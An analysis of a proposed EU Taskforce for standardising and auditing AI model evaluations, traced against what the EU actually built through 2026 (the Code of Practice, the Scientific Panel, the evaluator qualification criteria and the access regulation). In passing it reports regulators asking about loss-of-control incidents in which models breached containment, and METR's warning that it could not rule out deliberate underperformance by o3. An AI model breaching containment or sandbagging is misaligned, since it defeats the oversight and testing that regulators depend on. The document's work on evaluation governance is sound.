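The two sources disagree somewhat about how detailed the standards should be. Manheim and colleagues favour broad principles supplemented by minimum rules, and cite research linking principles to better audits. Raji and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which more rule-based standards reduced errors and made auditors more independent, but they also warn that too much detail encourages box-ticking. The evidence does not settle the matter for AI. A rule on how to report repeated runs seems safe enough, but a rule prescribing a single elicitation method would become outdated.

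Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation as a European precedent. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other signatories promised to develop, fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to their data. This shows that large technology companies will sign a promise to admit vetted outsiders. It is a weak precedent for the rest of the proposal, because that body's job was to vet researchers and their projects, not to write testing standards or audit a regulator.

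### Advice and authority

Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires the Panel to "advise and support" the AI Office. The proposal's Appendix A marks only one of the Panel's eight tasks, contributing to tools and methods for evaluation, as suitable for the Taskforce to take over in whole or in part. It marks two others, alerts about systemic risks and work on tools and templates, as complementary, and the remaining five as outside the Taskforce's mandate.

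The one suitable task reasonably covers writing standards and matching risks to tests, but it does not cover approving evaluators or auditing the AI Office. Paskov and colleagues do not explain where those powers would come from. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate models on its behalf. The Taskforce could advise the Commission to reject an evaluator, but the Commission could ignore the advice. The Forum would not be a better source of authority, because it also only advises.

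Auditing the AI Office from within the Panel would be particularly awkward because the Commission appoints the Panel's members and the AI Office helps to run its secretariat. The secretariat must also agree to the Panel's rules of procedure. The evidence that auditors are more lenient with whoever selects and pays them applies here too.

The Panel has some safeguards. Its members may not take instructions from anyone, and the secretariat must publish their opinions unless doing so would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests. This would make a critical audit difficult to suppress. Panel members may also carry out evaluations for the European Commission, but its rules require their removal from any current Panel task where this work could compromise their independence.

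The proposal would fit the Act better if the Taskforce published opinions on evaluators and on the AI Office's tests, and left the decisions to the Commission. The Taskforce would then have less power than the PCAOB, but this would not require an amendment to the Act. Binding oversight of the AI Office would probably need a separate institution.

Another problem is that model auditors could belong to the body that vets them. A member firm could help approve itself, keep out a competitor, or favour standards that suited its software. Congress guarded against this kind of conflict at the PCAOB through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars the board's members from sharing in an accounting firm's profits and allows only two of the five to be certified public accountants.

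The Panel's rules would solve part of this problem. They exclude anyone whose contract with a provider could affect their independence, which would probably rule out staff of a firm that depends on such contracts. But someone from an evaluator funded by governments or donors could still sit on the Panel and judge that evaluator's rivals. The Taskforce could require members to stand aside from decisions about their own firm and its competitors, or recruit people who had left the business. Excluding all working evaluators would be simpler, but the Taskforce would lose much of the practical knowledge it needs.

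### Recruitment, delay and capture

Paskov and colleagues worry that the Taskforce could not match industry salaries and that restrictions on hiring people with industry ties would make recruitment even harder. They recommend sufficient pay, flexible working and more freedom in hiring. The Panel's later rules allow little of this. The Commission pays members only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so a full Panel can include at most 12 people from elsewhere. This limit is tight because so many of the experienced evaluators are in the United States and Britain.

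Paskov and her co-authors also fear that bureaucracy would prevent the Taskforce from keeping up with AI, so they propose giving it the authority and political backing to design its own procedures. Delays to the Panel and the Forum have since supported this fear. Applications for the Panel closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Selecting them took more than eight months, most of the twelve-month cycle in which the Taskforce was supposed to revise its standards. The Forum took about as long, and civil society groups complained about the delay and the lack of information in a letter that Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

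However, faster hiring can conflict with independence, because checks for conflicts of interest take time and are one of the few defences against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Paskov and colleagues mention capture only briefly, among the standard problems of such bodies, and offer no specific remedy.

The risk is serious because the Taskforce would depend on continuing exchanges with the providers' experts. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Rotating the people who audit each provider might help, though new auditors would be less familiar with its systems.

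Some alternatives listed by Paskov and colleagues would avoid these problems. Bounties for finding risks don't require an approved list of evaluators, and shared testing infrastructure would be useful whoever wrote the standards. Open competitions could supply the Taskforce with new tests. The AI Office could not use any of these to determine whether a particular provider had tested its model properly. Compulsory information sharing would at least give officials the evidence to judge this, and unlike the commitments in Appendix B, it would apply to companies that refused to sign the Code.

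## Reactions and what the EU built from 2025 to November 2026

Paskov and her co-authors did the most to take the proposal further. In 2025 they published a new version through RAND, *Toward Best Practices for AI Evaluation and Governance*. RAND lists Paskov, Soder and Smith as its authors, but not Berglund. Soder and Paskov also each published related work that spring, on outside testing and on good practice.

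### Outside testing and good practice

By March 2025 the Code of Practice had reached its third draft, and people were still arguing about whether it should require providers to let outsiders assess a model before release. Soder and Oueslati (2025) supported this requirement in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. The question also mattered for the Taskforce, because vetting outside evaluators achieves little if providers don't have to hire them.

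Their main argument is that testers have so much choice over method that a provider testing its own model can bias the result. They add that EU law already requires yearly outside audits of very large online platforms, and independent checks on medical devices and some machines. These precedents show that the EU can impose outside checks, but not that the checks work. Another argument is that a small company building on a large AI company's model has to accept the model as it is, whereas a car manufacturer can usually demand certificates from its suppliers.

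Skilled evaluators were scarce, so Soder and Oueslati proposed an exemption for any provider that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified evaluator. They also wanted public grants for evaluators and an accreditation scheme under the AI Office. The 2024 proposal would have had independent experts approve evaluators.

The AI Office started a Network of Evaluators, which brings together research institutes, companies and government bodies to refine test methods. According to the European Commission, the network grew out of a December 2024 workshop with more than 70 organisations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that the network peer-reviewed third-party evaluations at a second workshop in late April 2025. The Commission wanted the results for its coming rules on model evaluations. The peer review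 resembled the audits that the Taskforce would have carried out, but the Commission said at the time that it planned no more workshops.

RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* on 1 May 2025. Paskov wrote it with Michael Byun, Kevin Wei and Toby Webster. It collects practices for benchmarks, human uplift studies and evaluations in general, and sorts them into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The practices are meant to improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The paper omits portability, the fourth criterion in the 2024 proposal, possibly because it depends on shared software and formats, which a single tester can do little about.

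### What the Code of Practice asks

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes. RAND had listed the same three criteria two months earlier, but they are ordinary terms in the social sciences, so the drafters could easily have arrived at them without RAND.

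Providers that sign the Code promise state-of-the-art evaluations, but they choose the methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists benchmarks, adversarial testing, human uplift studies, simulations and open-ended testing for unexpected abilities among the options. An official could now object that a quick benchmark run lacked external validity, though the provider could still reply that the Code sets no minimum number of attempts.

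The Code goes further than an evaluation standard would by requiring signatories to set risk tiers in advance and leave a safety margin. The margin allows for weaknesses in the tests, including elicitation that failed to bring out everything the model can do, so a score just below the threshold on a small test is not a clear pass.

The Code also gives outside evaluators two roles, one of which is testing models before release. Under Appendix 3, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators do this unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. This is close to what Soder and Oueslati had asked for.

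After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including versions with few safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. Signatories may not take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Those rules should normally allow publication within 30 business days.

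The Code does not create or fund a body like the Taskforce. Signatories now produce some of the documentation that Paskov and her co-authors wanted, in the form of safety frameworks and reports on each model, but they send it to the regulator, the AI Office. The Code gives the Scientific Panel a small role, since signatories should consider the Panel's guidance when they identify risks.

The companies that signed the Code set up a "Signatory Taskforce" to apply it consistently, and the AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It differs from the proposed Taskforce, which would have audited these companies' tests. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the members discussed the chapters on safety and copyright with the AI Office, as CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*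 (2026) reported.

The Commission's page lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the best-known developers of open-weight models, are not on the list, so the promises about outside evaluators do not bind them.

The Code will also change more slowly than the Taskforce's standards would have. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, whereas Paskov and colleagues suggested every twelve months, though the Office can issue guidance between reviews. Signatories then have to sign the new version, and the European Commission confirms that they may withdraw at any time. A much stricter version could therefore lose some of the companies it was meant for.

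### The published reaction

Only one article, by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, discusses the proposal directly. No published work appears to examine the Taskforce's design in detail or criticise it. Many workshop papers get no response at all, so this limited attention is weak evidence about the proposal's merits.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that test methods are advancing faster than the standards that would make results comparable between countries. He cites the proposal and its four criteria, and agrees that qualified evaluators are scarce. But he does not ask for a Taskforce. He wants the AI Office to draw on the proposal for a common reporting format, which would state

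- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and what access they had
- who they were
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- what statistical tests they used
- which hazards they covered, and the known limitations.

A common reporting format requires much less of providers than a common testing method. If one provider gives its model 20 attempts at a simulated break-in and another allows 100, a common format lets a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra see at once that the first result is weak, because both providers fill in the same form. A common method would require the first provider to run a better test.

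Christoph prefers the format because different methods can reveal different risks. It would also need updating less often, since testers could describe a new way of eliciting a model's abilities on the same form. But a bad test can still be reported well. Regulators would have to decide whether 20 attempts are enough, and without an agreed minimum, two of them may decide differently. The Taskforce would have standardised both testing methods and reporting, and Christoph has taken up only reporting, the less controversial half.

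Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) also wanted better evaluation reports. In *EvalCards*, they found that existing reports were weak on reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and they drafted a short format for summarising evaluations.

Christoph also suggests a version of the Brussels effect that would be easier to achieve because it doesn't depend on other governments adopting EU law. If one report satisfied several regulators, companies would use the European format everywhere to save work. He concedes that this applies best to countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may want their own system. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is the obvious example.

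### The Panel and the Forum begin work

In 2026, EU bodies took on most of the Taskforce's intended work, at least in part. The AI Act had already provided for the Panel, the Forum and rules on access to models, and the Commission did not mention the 2024 paper in its announcements, so the similarities are not evidence that the paper influenced the EU.

The Commission filled all 60 seats on the Scientific Panel on 1 June, for two-year terms. It lists evaluation methodologies among the Panel's subjects and standardisation among the Forum's. The Panel and the Forum, the two candidate hosts for the Taskforce, thus each cover part of its field, but neither has a dedicated group with the Taskforce's mandate.

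The proposed Taskforce's first duty was to keep a list of systemic risks and match each with an experiment. The Code already names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, reviews the existing tests for each. It finds that cybersecurity tests are quite mature and manipulation tests are at an early stage, and it calls for more standardisation.

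His study comes closest to the matching exercise that Paskov and colleagues had in mind, but its purpose was to help the Commission decide which models pose systemic risk. He proposed using safety benchmarks as well as measures of capability, so that a model could qualify because it behaved dangerously, even if it was not among the most capable. He suggested reserving the costly tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk uses.

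The Panel's first work has been on incidents. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Taskforce would have used answers like these to revise its risk descriptions and tests.

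On 23 November the Panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions, and members discussed what their initial work should cover, including evaluations and the four risks in the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Panel was therefore still settling the scope of its work on evaluations almost six months after its appointment and two years after the Taskforce paper. A separate Taskforce might have started sooner, but it would have had to wait for the same appointments.

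### Who may evaluate a model

The AI Office has moved faster on the quality of evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to discuss what qualifications and independence the AI Office should expect of the evaluators that providers hire. The Office chose 20 organisations, and 19 attended the online workshop on 15 July.

The Office presented a plan for scoring evaluators on whether they know the relevant field, have the skills to test models, and are free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clearer wording and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* appeared with the workshop report on 21 October. It mentions both positive feedback and concerns,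 and describes the report as the Office's current views, which may change.

This comes closest to the Taskforce's duty to approve evaluators, and the Office's version is better in some ways. The Office decides whether providers comply with the Act, so its opinion of an evaluator carries weight that a purely advisory body's would not. A score can also distinguish a strong evaluator from a barely adequate one, which a list of approved firms cannot.

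A conflict of interest remains, however. The Office selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them will probably receive scores under a system they helped to revise. Consulting them is less risky than letting them decide, but the Office should still publish what each participant argued for.

A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office asks whether public tiers of qualification would help and who could grade the evaluators, suggesting itself as an example. It also asks when a provider may redact or delay a report. The Office has evidently not settled who should judge evaluators in the long run, and a body like the Taskforce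 could fill that role.

### Access to models and checks on the tests

The Commission published draft rules for its own evaluations in March 2026 and adopted the final text on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models began.

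*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch what the testers do.

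This access is about as deep as Paskov and her co-authors wanted for the Taskforce, and it applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code. The regulation does not mention versions without safety mitigations, but employee-level access should include them wherever a company's staff use them. However, access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. EU law requires proportionality, and Mougan and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for judging whether an evaluation is proportionate. A provider that objects to a request for its weights will probably dispute proportionality first.

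Some critics wanted the draft to go further. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the access powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He cited METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup could not rule out deliberate underperformance. But he thought the rules on experts' independence were too weak. The draft required the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with providers over the previous 12 months, whereas the European Medicines Agency looks back three years at employment in the drug industry.

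The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment, and lets the Commission dismiss those who do not. Uuk had asked for all three provisions. He also wanted to ban experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the regulation does not include this ban, so an expert could still be lenient towards a future employer.

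Uuk would relax the rules until August 2028, letting people move straight from a provider to evaluating models for the Commission, because so few others are qualified. Paskov and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they weighed the Panel against the Forum.

The Commission can choose its experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The last option fits poorly with the Taskforce's duty to audit the AI Office's tests, because the Panel would supply testers whom it was supposed to check under the proposal. The AI Office can review the tests of providers and their evaluators, but no expert body is assigned to review the Office's own tests. Publishing the results would help outsiders review them. Uuk asked for published summaries, but the adopted rules, which cover access, experts, proceedings and confidentiality, do not seem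 to require them.

### Standards from other bodies

Some of the missing standards have come from outside the EU's institutions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It resembles the rules of conduct that the Taskforce would have written, but evaluators wrote it for themselves. Christoph says AEF-1 covers independence, depth of access and transparency. He wants the Commission to endorse it and add a light accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

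The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on the tests themselves. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. It completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI (2026), the British member.

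According to the document, evaluators should define what they are measuring, check whether a benchmark has become too easy or leaked into training data, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. They should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. This is sensible, because if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record each change and its effect.

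This is probably the closest any official body has come to the standards that Paskov and colleagues asked for, but it is voluntary and fairly narrow. It covers existing automated tests and excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A provider would need several of these to find out whether its model could help somebody build a weapon. For uplift studies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to RAND's list of May 2025. This referral is the clearest sign that official testers have taken up Paskov and colleagues' work, though they took up the list of practices and not the Taskforce.

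Formal European standards are further off. CEN and CENELEC are still working mainly on standards for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up this work, aiming to publish by late 2026. The standards are at different stages, and the Commission is considering reforms to the whole standards system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*.
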